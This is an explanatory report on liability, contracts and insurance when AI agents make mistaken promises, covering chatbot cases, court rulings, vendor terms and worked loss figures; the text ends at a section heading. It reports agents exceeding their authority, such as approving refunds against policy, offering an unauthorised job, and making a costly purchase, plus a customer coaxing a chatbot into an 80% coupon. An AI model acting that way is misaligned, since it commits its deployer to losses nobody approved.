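# Who pays when an AI agent makes a mistaken commitment: contracts, insurance and required controls

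## How a mistaken promise by an AI agent becomes a loss, and who can bear it

An AI agent is an AI system that takes actions, such as sending offers, making payments or placing orders, with little or no human review of each one. Companies use agents to quote prices, grant refunds and negotiate with suppliers, and some consumers have begun to use them to shop. Some of the promises agents make are mistakes, and the resulting loss can fall on the company that used the agent, the customer who relied on it, the firm that supplied the software, a card issuer or an insurer. Who bears it depends on contract law, commercial agreements and the wording of insurance policies.

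In a typical case, Zach Giacomelli wanted to sell his 2021 BMW X3 back to BMW Toronto, where he had bought it. The dealership's chatbot, "Quinn", texted him some questions about the car and then offered C$27,162.79, exactly what he still owed on it. A salesperson soon phoned to say that Quinn was a chatbot, that the offer was an error, and that the dealership would pay at most C$20,000. The dealership told CBC News that, because of an employee's miscommunication, the chatbot had treated the amount Giacomelli owed as the amount the dealership was willing to pay (Edelstein 2026, *BMW Dealer Forced to Pay $5,000 Extra for Used X3*). It reinstated the offer after CBC News got in touch, and by its own valuation overpaid by a little over C$7,000.

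Quinn's text was a commitment, meaning a statement or action by an agent that another party can hold the company to, such as a price, refund, order or accepted term. (Whether Giacomelli could legally have held the dealership to it is contestable.) An erroneous commitment is one that the company did not authorise, or would not have made had it known the facts. The second condition covers cases like Quinn's, where an agent stays within its task, here making offers, and still commits its deployer, the company that uses it, to a bad deal.

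*Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) defines "agent" more narrowly, as a system that receives high-level instructions, forms plans and takes consequential actions. This would exclude a chatbot that only answers questions. The distinction matters little when deciding who bears a loss, because a wrongly quoted price can cost as much as a wrongly executed order.

### Four kinds of erroneous commitment

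Wrong prices and discounts are the simplest kind of mistaken promise. An agent at the Australian supermarket chain Woolworths gave wrong prices, probably because it lacked a reliable connection to current price data. According to the University of Sydney's *Woolworths AI agent rambled about its mother* (2026), language models answer from learned patterns and have no access to current prices unless someone connects them to a live database. A weak connection produces old prices, potentially for every customer who asks. Customers can also talk an agent into a discount. For example, Hinojosa's *The Bot Gave Away the Store* describes a small British business whose chatbot issued a coupon for 80% off after about an hour of persuasion. The customer placed an order worth thousands of pounds, which the business cancelled. This story rests on a social media post, so it is weak evidence.

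An agent can also misstate a policy, as when Air Canada's chatbot told a passenger that he could buy a full-price ticket and claim a bereavement refund later. The cost of such a mistake depends on how many people the misstated policy would benefit.

Agents that shop for their users can make unwanted purchases. The founder of a San Francisco startup told an agent to get him a speaking opportunity at the World Economic Forum in Davos, and it secured one for $30,000, which he could not afford. In CBS News' *AI "agents" can do your shopping. Should you let them?*, the head of the company that supplied the agent said such problems can arise when a user's instructions conflict. Most cases will involve smaller sums. AARP, the American association for older people, reports that OpenAI's Operator, an early shopping agent, spent $31 on a dozen eggs.

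The remaining kind is acceptance of bad contract terms, for which there are some measurements as well as anecdotes. The anecdotes come from Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), an experiment in which AI agents ran a small shop in the company's offices. An employee proposed a contract to fix the price of onions for January. The agents drafted terms for 400 pounds at $0.65 a pound, with the two sides to settle any difference from the later market price. They were ready to go ahead until another employee pointed out that a 1958 US law bans such contracts. The shop's agent also offered a staff member a security job at $10 an hour, well under California's minimum wage, though it had no authority to hire anyone.

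In *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, Liang and Xu (2026) ran 9,840 negotiations between agents built on nine models. In each, a buyer with private knowledge of demand bargained with a seller over a quantity and a payment. The weakest tier of models accepted contracts that lost money for one party in 19.2% of negotiations, compared with 0.6% for the middle tier and 0.0% for the strongest. The prompts gave the agents the profit formulas they needed to spot a losing deal. These rates are for models without the approval steps and cost checks that a real procurement system would have.

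Buying a better model may not solve this problem. In *Who Should Know What?* (2026), Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 tried to accept offers that would have lost it money in simple bargaining over a single good, even though it knew its own value or cost. A safeguard in the experiment blocked one such trade. The games and models differ between the two papers, so the results don't contradict each other, but a deployer should not budget zero for these losses because of a model's tier.

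An AI agent can cause a loss by making a mistaken promise, but also by deleting a production database or leaking passwords. Insurers sort these losses by what happened to whom, though engineers may see them all as one kind of failure. Li's *The New Liability Surface of AI Agents* gives two hypothetical cases from an actuary's point of view. An agent that leaks its workspace credentials causes a loss that falls under a cyber policy, which covers breaches, outages and the cost of putting them right. An agent that sends a binding settlement offer to the wrong claimant causes a loss that falls under an errors and omissions policy, which covers claims that a company's professional or technology services caused a client financial loss. Mistaken commitments mostly cause pure economic loss, which is financial loss without injury or property damage, so policies that cover only those two harms do not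 help.

### From the promise to the final payer

A loss like the one in Toronto passes through three stages. The first is legal and determines whether the company must honour the promise. If the dealership could withdraw the offer, Giacomelli was left with a debt of C$27,000 and a car the dealership valued at C$20,000; otherwise, the dealership had to bear the C$7,000 difference. Giacomelli had replied with a slightly higher counteroffer, which makes it less clear whether there was an agreement, but a lawyer consulted by CBC News thought it reasonable to believe there was one because the chatbot had arranged a meeting to "lock it in".

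No court ruled on it, or on the similar case in KSL's *What is a company's obligation when AI chatbot makes a promise*, where a home-warranty company's chatbot agreed to pay a customer $3,000 towards a new air conditioner. The company first refused, telling him that the AI had been running for about a week and was confusing people. It paid after KSL, a Utah broadcaster, contacted it. *AI shopping agents are coming. No one is ready for them* (Kahn, 2026) reports that Matt Maher, who runs a technology research firm, expects customers to blame the shop and want their money back whatever its terms and conditions provide. He calls this pressure "perceptual liability". So companies will sometimes accept losses that they might not have had to bear by law. A liability policy covers what a company legally owes, so it would not cover payments made only for goodwill.

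Contracts may then move the cost to someone else. A deployer can try to recover the loss from its AI vendor, but the vendor will often have a defence. In *Insurers face hidden AI liability as agent risks multiply*, Rosanes expects the business to blame the system's developer, and the developer to reply that the business misconfigured the agent or gave it too much access. Any supplier of Quinn could easily have made that argument, because the dealership itself traced the error to an employee. Contracts can also shift a loss to customers, through website terms, or to a payment firm. American Express, for example, has promised to protect eligible cardholders from charges caused by AI agent error when they use specified agents. There is no settled pattern yet. At the panel Kahn covered, Courtney Robinson of the finance platform Akoya said that liability for unintended purchases is "being negotiated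 company to company", which in practice favours whoever has the stronger bargaining position.

Insurance may then cover part of the remaining loss. This order is simplified, because an insurer sometimes pays first and then pursues the vendor in the company's place. It is still the right order for analysing a loss, because an insurer will want to know what the company owed and what it could have recovered elsewhere.

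### Insurance terms in small sums

Suppose a shop pays a premium of $1,000 a year for insurance against mistakes in its services. The policy has a deductible of $500, the part of each claim that the shop pays itself, and a policy limit of $10,000, the most the insurer will pay in the year. The shop's agent gives a customer wrong information, and the customer claims $3,000. The shop pays $500 and the insurer pays $2,500. Later in the year, another customer has a valid claim for $15,000. Only $7,500 of the limit is left, so the insurer pays that and the shop pays the other $7,500.

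An exclusion is a policy term that removes a kind of loss from cover. If the policy excluded losses caused by generative AI, the shop would pay the full $18,000 itself, on top of the premium.

Both of those claims involved liability, because an outsider demanded money from the shop. If instead the agent orders 200 chairs where the shop wanted 20, and returning the surplus costs $1,500, the shop itself has lost money, which is called a first-party loss. A policy can cover liability but not first-party losses, or the reverse. This distinction is especially awkward for mistaken commitments, because whether anyone makes a claim can depend on how the shop responds. A shop that refuses to honour a mistaken discount may face a claim, while one that honours it earns less on the sale but faces no claim.

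Underwriting is the insurer's work of deciding whom to cover, on what terms and at what price. If one shop in twenty has a claim each year that costs the insurer $10,000, the average cost per shop is $500, and the rest of the $1,000 premium pays for expenses, profit and the risk that the estimate is wrong. An underwriter who learned that the shop's agent could issue refunds of any size without approval might charge more, raise the deductible, or decline. The deductible does some work of its own here. Trout and colleagues describe it as a control on moral hazard, the tendency to take more risk once someone else is paying. (The lead author works at the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, or AIUC, which certifies and insures AI agents, so the report's case for more AI insurance comes from an interested party. Its definitions are standard.)

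Companies can shift risk through contracts and prices without buying insurance. Suppose the shop's contract with its AI vendor has a $5,000 liability cap, which is the most that one party can be made to pay the other. If the vendor is at fault for a $15,000 loss, the shop bears the other $10,000. Now suppose the vendor offers the same agent for $12,000 a year with the $5,000 cap, or for $14,000 with a $50,000 cap. The extra $2,000 works as a premium, although no insurer is involved. Similarly, if the shop expects $2,000 of losses from mistakes across 10,000 orders, it can spread them over its customers by adding 20 cents to each order. A company that does none of this bears whatever losses the law leaves with it.

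### The running example

This example uses an invented company and invented figures. The company sells office equipment, and its AI agent quotes prices and grants discounts to customers.

| Assumption | Figure |
| --- | --- |
| Separate errors | 100 a year, costing $400 each |
| Chance each year that one wrong discount repeats across many orders | 5% |
| Size of the repeated error | 5,000 orders at $400 each, or $2 million |
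| Fee to the AI vendor | $60,000 a year |
| Deductible in the policy it is considering | $25,000 per claim |
| Policy limit | $1 million |

The $400 is what the seller loses if it honours the mistaken order. To keep the arithmetic simple, we assume that the number of separate errors is the same every year, that the repeated error happens at most once a year, and that there are no legal fees or lost customers.

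The expected annual loss, meaning the average over many years, has two parts:

- Separate errors: 100 × $400 = $40,000
- The repeated error: 5% × 5,000 × $400 = $100,000

Together they average $140,000 a year. The seller loses $40,000 in most years, but once every twenty years, on average, it loses $2,040,000. The chance of at least one such year in a decade is about 40%.

Two accounts in Digital Today suggest that the repeated error is realistic. In one, from an IBM vice president, a customer service agent ignored the refund policy and approved refunds on its own. In the other, a beverage maker's AI system failed to recognise new holiday labels and kept ordering more production, which left the company with hundreds of thousands of excess units. Neither account names the company or shows how often such errors happen, so the 5% is the least certain number in the table. At 2%, the repeated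 error would cost $40,000 a year on average, the same as the separate errors; at 10%, it would cost $200,000.

The two parts need different remedies. At $400 each, the separate errors fall far below the $25,000 deductible, so the policy would pay nothing. Insuring them would make little sense anyway, because the seller would pay an insurer $40,000 plus expenses to get $40,000 back. The seller can treat them as a running cost and reduce them with better price data and checks on individual quotes. The repeated error is too large to absorb as a running cost. The seller needs a control that stops a wrong discount before it reaches thousands of orders, and another party with enough money to share the loss if that control fails. The policy would cover at most half of the $2 million, and only if its wording treats the 5,000 orders as one claim. Recovering a year's fees from the vendor would cover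 3%.

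## Deciding whether the company is bound by what its agent said

The office-equipment seller can expect to lose $140,000 a year if it honours every mistaken order. Sometimes the law lets it refuse, which reduces the loss or leaves it with the customer. To determine whether the seller can refuse, a lawyer would work through roughly the questions below, in this order. They follow the common law of contract and negligence, which is broadly similar in Canada, England, Singapore and the US. Courts in Germany and China start from legal codes instead.

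| Question | If yes | If no |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Did the agent make an offer that the customer accepted? | There may be a contract, so the company performs or pays damages | The customer can complain only of a misleading statement |
| Does the agent's statement count as the company's own? | Go on to the next question | The company owes nothing |
| Did the customer reasonably rely on it? (Misleading statements only) | The company pays what the reliance cost | The company owes nothing |
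| Did the customer know that the offer was a mistake? | The contract usually falls away, and the customer gets a refund | The contract stands |
| Did the customer accept a term that lets the company correct errors? | The term decides, usually by cancellation and refund | The customer keeps the contract or the claim |

### An offer, or only information

An offer is a statement that a reasonable customer would take as a promise to go through with the deal if they accept. "This copier is yours for $3,600" is an offer, while "Business customers can claim a 10% rebate after purchase" describes a policy.

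A listed price is usually only an invitation. The customer makes the offer by ordering, and the seller can still decline. If an agent both quotes the price and confirms the order, the seller loses that chance to decline. In *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020), the Singapore Court of Appeal recalled an old English case about an automatic ticket machine, in which the owner makes the offer by holding the machine out as ready to take money, and the customer accepts by paying. An agent that sends a checkout link looks much the same. A seller that wants to keep the chance to decline can make its quotes subject to confirmation and have a separate system check the price before it confirms.

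The distinction affects how much the company pays. Suppose the agent offers a $4,000 copier for $3,600 by mistake. If that makes a contract, the customer can claim the copier at $3,600 or, if the seller refuses, the extra cost of buying one elsewhere, which is $400 if everyone else charges $4,000. If the agent only misdescribed a rebate, damages should put the customer where accurate information would have left them. A customer who would have paid $4,000 anyway has lost nothing. One who passed up a rival's price of $3,850 has lost $150. (Insurers care about the distinction too, because they often treat liability that a company took on by contract differently from liability for carelessness.)

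The Air Canada case was about misleading information. In November 2022 Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had just died, asked the airline's chatbot about bereavement fares. The chatbot replied that a passenger who had already travelled could apply for the lower fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue, but it linked to a page giving the opposite rule. Moffatt booked two flights at full price, applied for the lower fare within the week, and exchanged emails with the airline for months. An employee conceded that the chatbot had used "misleading words", but Air Canada would not refund the difference.

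British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, in *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), treated this as negligent misrepresentation, a careless false statement that causes loss. The customer has to prove five things: that the company owed a duty of care, that the statement was untrue or misleading, that the company was careless in making it, that the customer reasonably relied on it, and that the reliance caused a loss. The tribunal found all five and ordered Air Canada to pay C$812.02, made up of C$650.88 in damages, C$36.14 in interest and C$125 in fees. (The two fares add up to C$10 more than the total the tribunal used, so Moffatt should have got slightly more.)

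The tribunal stated the misrepresentation measure of damages but awarded the difference between the full fare and the bereavement fare, which is what Moffatt would have received if the chatbot's statement had been a binding promise. A stricter tribunal might have asked what Moffatt would have done with the right information. Moffatt's evidence was that there would have been no last-minute trip at full fare, which makes the loss harder to measure. In small claims, a company may therefore have to pay the value of its agent's promise even if there was no contract. Other courts do not have to follow a small-claims decision, though many lawyers cite this one.

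### Whose statement it is

Air Canada argued, without explaining why, that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal member took this to mean that the chatbot was "a separate legal entity" responsible for its own actions, and called the argument "a remarkable submission". The chatbot was part of the airline's website, and the airline was responsible for everything on it, whether the information came from a fixed page or a chatbot.

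On 12 May 2026, Germany's Higher Regional Court of Hamm rejected a more developed version of the argument. Aesthetify, a company offering beauty treatments, had argued that its chatbot worked autonomously and that an outside firm had built it. The consumer association Verbraucherzentrale NRW sued after the chatbot, answering a question on the company's website, confirmed that the two managing directors were specialists in plastic and aesthetic surgery. They were doctors, but neither had completed any specialist training. The website had never claimed that they had, so accurate source material did not prevent the error.

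The court held that the chatbot was a technical tool over which the company had enough control. It cited as evidence that the false answers stopped after the company responded to the complaint by adding an instruction and a keyword filter. It ordered Aesthetify to stop making the claims, with a fine of up to €250,000 for each breach, and to pay €260 towards the cost of the warning letter. According to CMS's *Verbraucherzentrale Nordrhein-Westfalen e.V. v. Aesthetify GmbH* (2026), the judgment was not final in June 2026 because the court had allowed an appeal to the Federal Court of Justice. Later in May a Munich court, LG München I (2026), similarly held that a search engine's AI-written overviews are the operator's own content.

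A Chinese ruling seems to point the other way. In June 2025 a user asked an AI app about a university, and it described a campus that did not exist. When he objected, the app replied that he would get ¥100,000 (about $14,000) if the information was wrong, and that he could sue in the Hangzhou Internet Court. He sued for ¥9,999, arguing that the reply was a binding promise of compensation, according to CTILS's *Chinese AI Service Provider Found Not Liable for Generating AI "Hallucinations"*. *Hangzhou AI hallucination case*, by the lawyer Ivy Liang, reports that the court dismissed the claim in January 2026 and neither side appealed. The court held that an AI system is not a legal subject, cannot act as anyone's agent or representative, and cannot form an intention that binds its provider. According to Sixth Tone, the court also reasoned that the developer had not authorised the system to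 express intent on its behalf.

The Canadian, German and Chinese rulings conflict less than they seem to. None of them treats software as a legal person. The Canadian and German rulings therefore attributed the software's statements to the company, while the Hangzhou ruling attributed the promise to no one. The cases differ in the job each company had given its system. Air Canada installed its chatbot to answer customers' questions, including questions about fares. The Hangzhou developer ran a general question-answering app, which few people would expect to offer users the developer's money. A shop that tells its agent to quote prices has authorised it to make such statements, so the shop would be unwise to rely on the Hangzhou reasoning.

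The cases also involved different legal claims. Moffatt's claim was about a careless statement and the Hamm case was about misleading commercial practices, so neither case decided whether a chatbot's promise can form a contract. The Hangzhou court did decide whether one such promise formed a contract, and *Quoine* was mainly about contracts.

Courts could instead treat an AI agent like a human one. Under the doctrine of apparent authority, an agent can bind a company if the company led others reasonably to believe that the agent had the power to do so. A shop that puts a salesperson behind the counter can't escape a sale by showing that it had privately forbidden discounts. The argument for extending this to software is that the customer is in the same position. The company chose the system, put its name on it and let it quote prices, and the customer can't see its instructions. The doctrine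 is sensibly limited to reasonable beliefs. A customer can reasonably believe that a sales agent may take 10% off, but an employee who knew that Anthropic's experimental agent was there to run a small shop could hardly have believed that it had authority to hire security staff.

Software cannot consent to act as an agent, which is a good argument against treating an AI system as an agent in law. Full agency requires both sides to agree. The agent agrees to act for the principal, owes it loyalty, and may be personally liable to the customer for claiming authority it lacks. Software cannot take on these duties and has no money to pay anyone. The argument is weaker against apparent authority, which depends on how the company behaved towards the customer and not on what the agent agreed to.

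The tool view and the authority view usually lead to the same result, but they differ when the agent makes a strange promise. The tool view treats the promise as the company's own, so the company has to prove that the customer knew it was a mistake. Under apparent authority, the customer has to prove that it was reasonable to think the agent had authority to make such a promise. Deployers should therefore prefer the authority view, which treats the AI agent like a human one.

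US statutes partly settle whether an AI agent can bind a company. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *From Chatbot to Checkout*, 49 of the 50 states have adopted the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a 1999 model law. Proskauer's *Contract Law in the Age of Agentic AI* names New York as the exception. Under section 14 of the act, two electronic agents can form a contract even if no individual knew of their actions or reviewed the terms. An electronic agent and a person can also form one. The drafters explained that the necessary intention comes from programming and using the machine. They regarded electronic agents as tools, but foresaw that programs might one day act autonomously and left courts room to adapt the definition of an electronic agent.

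The federal E-SIGN Act similarly bars a court from refusing to enforce a contract solely because an electronic agent helped to form it, but only if the agent's action is "legally attributable to the person to be bound" (Justia). The Act's definition of an electronic agent covers programs that start an action or respond without an individual's review at the time (OpenJurist), so it easily includes a language model. But neither statute specifies when the law should attribute an agent's unwanted promise to its deployer. Section 14 expressly leaves the terms of the contract to other law, and the drafters meant to leave the law of mistake unchanged.

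California has gone further for claims of harm. AB 316, enacted in 2025 and in force since January 2026, stops a defendant that developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that the AI "autonomously caused the harm". DLA Piper's *The emerging common law of chatbots* (2026) explains that the defendant can still dispute causation, foreseeability and how to divide fault. AB 316 removes a defence without creating a new claim, so a customer still has to prove a contract or a wrongful statement. As of June 2026, DLA Piper knew of no US decision like the Canadian or German one.

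The EU's new Product Liability Directive offers little help with mistaken commitments. It treats software as a product and applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. But it compensates only individuals, and only for death, injury (including psychological harm), damage to property and loss of data. According to its recitals, pure economic loss does not by itself lead to liability. A customer who paid too much because of a chatbot must therefore rely on contract or on national rules about misleading statements.

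### What the customer relied on and knew

Reliance was easy to prove in Moffatt's case. Air Canada pointed out that the correct rule was one click away, and the Civil Resolution Tribunal replied that customers do not have to check one part of a website against another. Aesthetify argued more broadly that everybody knows AI makes mistakes and checks its answers. The Hamm court found no basis for this. It thought many consumers trust a computer's answer more than a person's, and that the company would hardly have installed a chatbot if its customers distrusted chatbots.

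DLA Piper may go too far in seeing a possible trend towards holding companies "effectively" strictly liable, meaning liable no matter how careful they were. Air Canada gave the tribunal no information about its chatbot, so a company with good testing records could argue, as the airline did not, that it had been careful. Those records would not help where the agent made a contract, because a company can break a contract without being careless.

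The company's main way out of a contract is unilateral mistake, a mistake by one side that the other side takes advantage of. In Singapore, a contract is void if the other side actually knew of a mistake about one of its terms, and deliberately ignoring the obvious counts as knowing. If the other side only ought to have known, a court can set the contract aside only if that side also behaved unconscionably. English courts probably can't set a contract aside on that second basis, so a company there would have to prove actual knowledge.

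*Quoine* is the leading decision on what this means when programs make the contracts. Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange in Singapore and also placed most of the standing offers on it. In April 2017 it changed some passwords but forgot to update its own trading program, which lost access to outside prices, so offers on the exchange thinned out. The exchange's software then judged two customers who had borrowed to trade to be short of collateral, and automatically bought the cryptocurrency ether for them at the best price available. The sellers' offers it found came from B2C2, a trading firm whose program was set to ask 10 bitcoin per ether when the exchange had almost no offers. The market price was about 0.04 bitcoin. In 13 trades, B2C2 received about 3,092 bitcoin for ether worth roughly 12 bitcoin. Quoine reversed the trades the next day, and B2C2 sued it for breach of contract.

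B2C2 won that claim. The majority of the Singapore Court of Appeal held that the contracts formed when one program accepted the other's offer, although no person knew of them. To decide whether B2C2 had known of a mistake, the judges looked at its programmer's state of mind from when he wrote the program until the trades. He had chosen the fallback price mainly to protect the firm if something unexpected happened, not to exploit errors. The majority also found no mistake about the contracts' terms. Both programs had worked as designed, and the customers had wrongly assumed that the exchange would not break down.

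Jonathan Mance dissented, writing that computers are "outworkers, not overlords". His test was what a reasonable trader who knew the circumstances would have thought of the trades. Such a trader would easily have seen that something had gone wrong, since B2C2's own director emailed Quoine the next morning about a "Major Quoine database breakdown". The majority thought this test artificial because the parties had chosen to trade without a human check and had not bargained for a right to review the results.

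The majority's reasoning about mistakes works against a deployer. If the deployer's agent quotes a price $400 too low, a customer could argue that the deployer made no mistake about the price in the contract and was only wrong to assume that its agent would work. The deployer has two replies. First, the majority limited its approach to deterministic programs, which always give the same output for the same input, and to parties content with results within the programmed limits. A language model may invent a discount that nobody programmed. Second, where the customer is a person, the court can look at what the customer knew instead of searching for a programmer's state of mind.

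### Disclaimers

A warning that "AI can make mistakes" does not undo an accepted offer, so it is no substitute for a term that lets the company cancel a mispriced order. The warning may still show that the company took care, or that the customer should have checked. A warning helped the Hangzhou developer, and Liang concludes that clear warnings are essential for AI providers in China.

A correction term can let a company cancel a mistaken transaction, but only if the term is part of the contract. A risk statement on Quoine's website warned that the system might produce an "aberrant value" and that Quoine might then cancel the transaction. The Singapore Court of Appeal agreed with the trial judge that no term, express or implied, allowed Quoine to cancel. Quoine's user agreement also described filled orders as irreversible. Air Canada relied on its conditions of carriage but never gave the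 tribunal a copy.

For the office-equipment seller, the safest place for a correction term is on the screen where the customer places the order. The term should say only that the seller may cancel an order that contains a clear pricing error before dispatch, and will refund the customer in full. A blanket statement that nothing the agent says binds the company is riskier, because consumer law in many countries restricts such terms and a judge may wonder, as the Hamm court did, why the company gave the agent the job.

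### Three test cases

Suppose a seller's AI agent mistakenly offers a $4,000 copier for $3,600, and the customer accepts and pays. The offer counts as the seller's whether the agent is treated as a tool or as someone with apparent authority. Shops often give 10% off, so the customer had no reason to suspect a mistake. Unless a contract term lets the seller correct the error, the seller must deliver the copier or pay damages of around $400.

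In the running example, the repeated error produced 5,000 of these contracts. The size of the total does not make any one of them easier to escape, because each buyer saw a single ordinary discount. The seller's position improves only if word spreads that the price is wrong, because later buyers then know of the mistake. The seller can also withdraw offers that nobody has accepted yet, so catching the error after 500 orders would reduce the loss from $2 million to $200,000.

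A small British business cancelled an order after a customer spent an hour persuading its chatbot to issue an 80% discount coupon, and it was probably entitled to do so. The order was worth thousands of pounds, and the discount was so far from normal that a court could well infer that the customer knew the business did not intend it. If the customer did know, the contract is void and the business owes only a refund. In the customer's favour, hard bargaining is lawful, a customer may honestly think that persistence has paid off, and the coupon looks like something the company's own systems approved. The chat log would be important evidence, because inventing stories to get around the chatbot's instructions suggests such knowledge more strongly than repeatedly asking for a bulk discount.

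No court has decided such a case. The Hamm judges expressly left open whether a company is responsible for false statements that a user provokes with slanted questions. A business that wanted certainty would cap the discount its agent can give, so that it would not need to argue about what the customer was thinking.

Suppose a buyer's purchasing agent proposes that the seller pay 1% of the order price for each day of late delivery, and the seller's agent accepts. No human reads the term. In most of the US, the seller can't avoid it by arguing that nobody read it, because of section 14 of the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act. England's High Court similarly found in 2007 that insurers whose software issued policies automatically were bound by policies they did not yet know about. So if the delivery is late, the seller owes the money.

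The seller also cannot escape the term just because it is a poor bargain. Relief for mistake needs more than a bad deal, so a court would enforce most contracts like the loss-making ones that weak models accepted in Liang and Xu's experiments. If the term were absurd, say 100% a day, the answer would depend on a point that *Quoine* did not settle. When both sides use language models, no programmer chose the term or thought about it, so a court applying the majority's test would have little to examine. It could still ask, as Mance did, what a reasonable trader would have made of the term. Until a court chooses between these tests, companies that expect their agents to deal with each other can first sign an ordinary contract that gives each side a day or two to reject any term its agent has accepted.

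## Reading and negotiating the agreement with the AI vendor

If the office-equipment seller has to honour a mistaken discount, it can try to recover the cost from the vendor that supplied its agent. For the $4,000 copier sold for $3,600, the seller's lawyer would check whether any of the $400 is recoverable by reading the vendor agreement in roughly this order: who is responsible for what the agent says and does, what the vendor warrants, which losses the agreement excludes, what the vendor indemnifies, how high the liability cap is, and what insurance the vendor must carry. If the claim fails at an early clause, the later ones don't matter, so even a $10 million cap doesn't help the seller if the vendor made no promise that it could break.

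The seller's claim against the vendor also depends on what caused the discount. If the seller's price file was out of date, the seller has almost no claim. It has a reasonable claim, if the agreement allows it, when it had set a maximum discount of 5% in the vendor's software and the software let the agent offer 10% anyway.

Some sellers build their own agent on a model from a developer such as Anthropic or OpenAI. Others buy a finished agent, such as Intercom's customer-service agent, Fin. Sellers that buy one usually have no contract with the model's developer, so they can claim only against the agent's vendor.

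Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* took effect in June 2025 and still applied in May 2026, according to ConductAtlas' *Anthropic Commercial Terms*. OpenAI's services agreement dates from May 2025, and its *Service terms* (2026) add rules for particular products. Intercom's *Terms of Service* (2025) and its separate product terms both apply to Fin.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Intercom |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
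| Date of terms | June 2025 | May 2025; product rules November 2026 | April 2025; product terms undated |
| Who must check outputs | Customer | Customer | Customer |
| Vendor's warranty | None on outputs | Service matches its documentation; none on accuracy | None on outputs |
| Vendor's indemnity | Intellectual-property claims | Intellectual-property claims | None for outputs |
| Customer's indemnity to the vendor | Claims about the customer's data or prohibited uses | Claims about the customer's content, applications or breaches | Claims about customer data, which includes outputs |

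### Who is responsible for outputs and actions

Anthropic's customers must decide whether outputs suit their purpose, "including where human review is appropriate", before using or sharing them. OpenAI's customers are "solely responsible" for all use of outputs and for judging their accuracy. Intercom tells customers not to rely on Fin's output without evaluating it independently, for example through human review. Molin AI's *Terms of Service* also leave review to the customer.

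These clauses suit a tool that drafts text for an employee but fit an agent poorly, because companies buy agents so that nobody has to review each quote. In a dispute over the copier, the vendor can still argue that the seller should have checked the quote before it went out.

OpenAI's November 2026 rules cover the company's own agentic features, some of which it calls "dots". The customer decides what access and authority to give these features, is responsible for their actions and transactions, and must set "appropriate limits". If a payment goes wrong, the customer has to take it up with the bank or payment provider.

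A seller that had set a 5% limit could reply that it provided the oversight the agreement required. That reply helps only if the vendor promised that the limit would work.

### What the vendor warrants

A warranty is a contractual promise that something is or will be true, and the customer can claim damages if it turns out false. Anthropic supplies its services "as is" and expressly does not warrant that outputs are accurate or free of errors. OpenAI warrants that its services will match their documentation in all material respects, but it also does not warrant accuracy.

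Neither developer would therefore breach a warranty if its model repeated an old price. But if a vendor's documentation described a setting that blocks discounts above 5%, and the agent ignored that limit because the setting failed, the seller would have a claim under a warranty like OpenAI's, though not under "as is" terms.

Warranties of this kind are less common for AI than for other software. Mack's *Navigating AI Vendor Contracts and the Future of Law* cites data from TermScout, a company that rates contracts. Only 17% of the AI contracts warranted that the product would match its documentation, compared with 42% of contracts for online software generally. Vendors argue that firm warranties are hard to keep because AI is probabilistic. That is a good reason not to warrant what a model will write, since no vendor can promise that a model will never offer 10% off. But a vendor can still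 warrant a discount limit, because ordinary software can check each quote against the limit and block any that exceed it.

A service-level agreement doesn't cover an AI agent's mistaken commitments. Under Intercom's *Service Level Agreement* (2025), its agent Fin counts as available when it "can generate text responses to customer inquiries", whether or not those responses are correct. Fin would still count as available if it mistakenly offered every visitor 10% off.

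The seller also cannot rely on what the vendor's salesperson told it. Anthropic's terms, like many commercial contracts, state that they are the whole agreement between the parties. If the salesperson says that the agent never exceeds its discount limit, the seller should get that statement written into the signed contract.

### Which losses the agreement excludes

Lawyers distinguish direct losses, which follow naturally from a breach, from consequential losses, which arise from the customer's particular circumstances. If software breaks, the cost of repairing it is a direct loss, while the profit lost on a deal that fell through during the outage is usually consequential. Anthropic excludes consequential and indirect damages, "including lost profits, business, contracts, revenue, goodwill", among other items. OpenAI's exclusion also includes lost profits, but it does not apply to gross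 negligence or wilful misconduct.

The vendor will call the $400 lost revenue, since the seller took in $3,600 instead of $4,000. The seller will call it a direct loss, since wrong prices are the most natural result of a fault in software that quotes prices. The wording could mean that all lost revenue is excluded, or only lost revenue that is also consequential. The seller would have a better argument if the agent had charged $4,000 and then wrongly refunded $400, because the seller would have paid money out, even though its loss would be the same.

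*When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* (Xu, Dai and colleagues, 2026) observes that AI providers often disclaim consequential damages, which leaves users with uncompensated losses. Negotiating this exclusion away is unrealistic. Legal Evolution's *What is market for limitation of vendor liability* (2022) covers 289 negotiated agreements for low-risk IT services under US law. More than 94% of them limited the types of damages a customer could recover, and almost all of those excluded some form of indirect damages. Fewer than 5% of them restricted direct damages.

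The seller should therefore accept the exclusion but add a definition of direct loss, which could include the difference between the price the agent agreed and the lowest price the seller had authorised. This may be worth more than a higher cap, because without it the seller might recover nothing.

### What the indemnities cover

Anthropic promises to defend a customer, and to pay any resulting judgment, if an outsider claims that the customer's paid use of the service or its outputs violated an intellectual-property right. OpenAI gives a similar indemnity with a longer list of exceptions. Neither indemnity covers the copier, because a buyer who demands it at $3,600 relies on a contract of sale, which involves no copyright, patent or trademark. If the seller honours the discount, there is no outside claim to indemnify.

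These indemnities seem unlikely to cover many mistaken commitments. Suppose the agent promises free copies of another firm's design software with every copier, the seller supplies them, and the software firm sues. The developer could argue that the seller's copying, rather than the agent's promise, infringed the copyright. Anthropic also excludes claims that arise from combining its service with technology it did not provide, and most agents connected to a company's price list and order system involve such a combination. The indemnity also would not pay a copier buyer who never received the promised software. In TermScout's data, only 33% of AI contracts indemnified customers against intellectual-property claims.

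The indemnities customers give vendors are more likely to matter. Intercom's product terms treat Fin's outputs as customer data. Its terms of service make the customer solely responsible for the accuracy of customer data and require the customer to indemnify Intercom against third-party claims relating to it. If the copier's buyer sued both the seller and Intercom, the seller would probably have to pay Intercom's costs as well as its own. OpenAI's customers similarly indemnify it against third-party claims related to the applications they build.

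At both Anthropic and OpenAI, the liability cap does not apply to indemnities in either direction. A seller that can recover at most a year's fees from the developer could therefore owe the developer an unlimited amount. It should ask to remove claims caused by the developer's own breach from the indemnity it gives. (Anthropic's terms already do this.)

### The liability cap and where twelve months comes from

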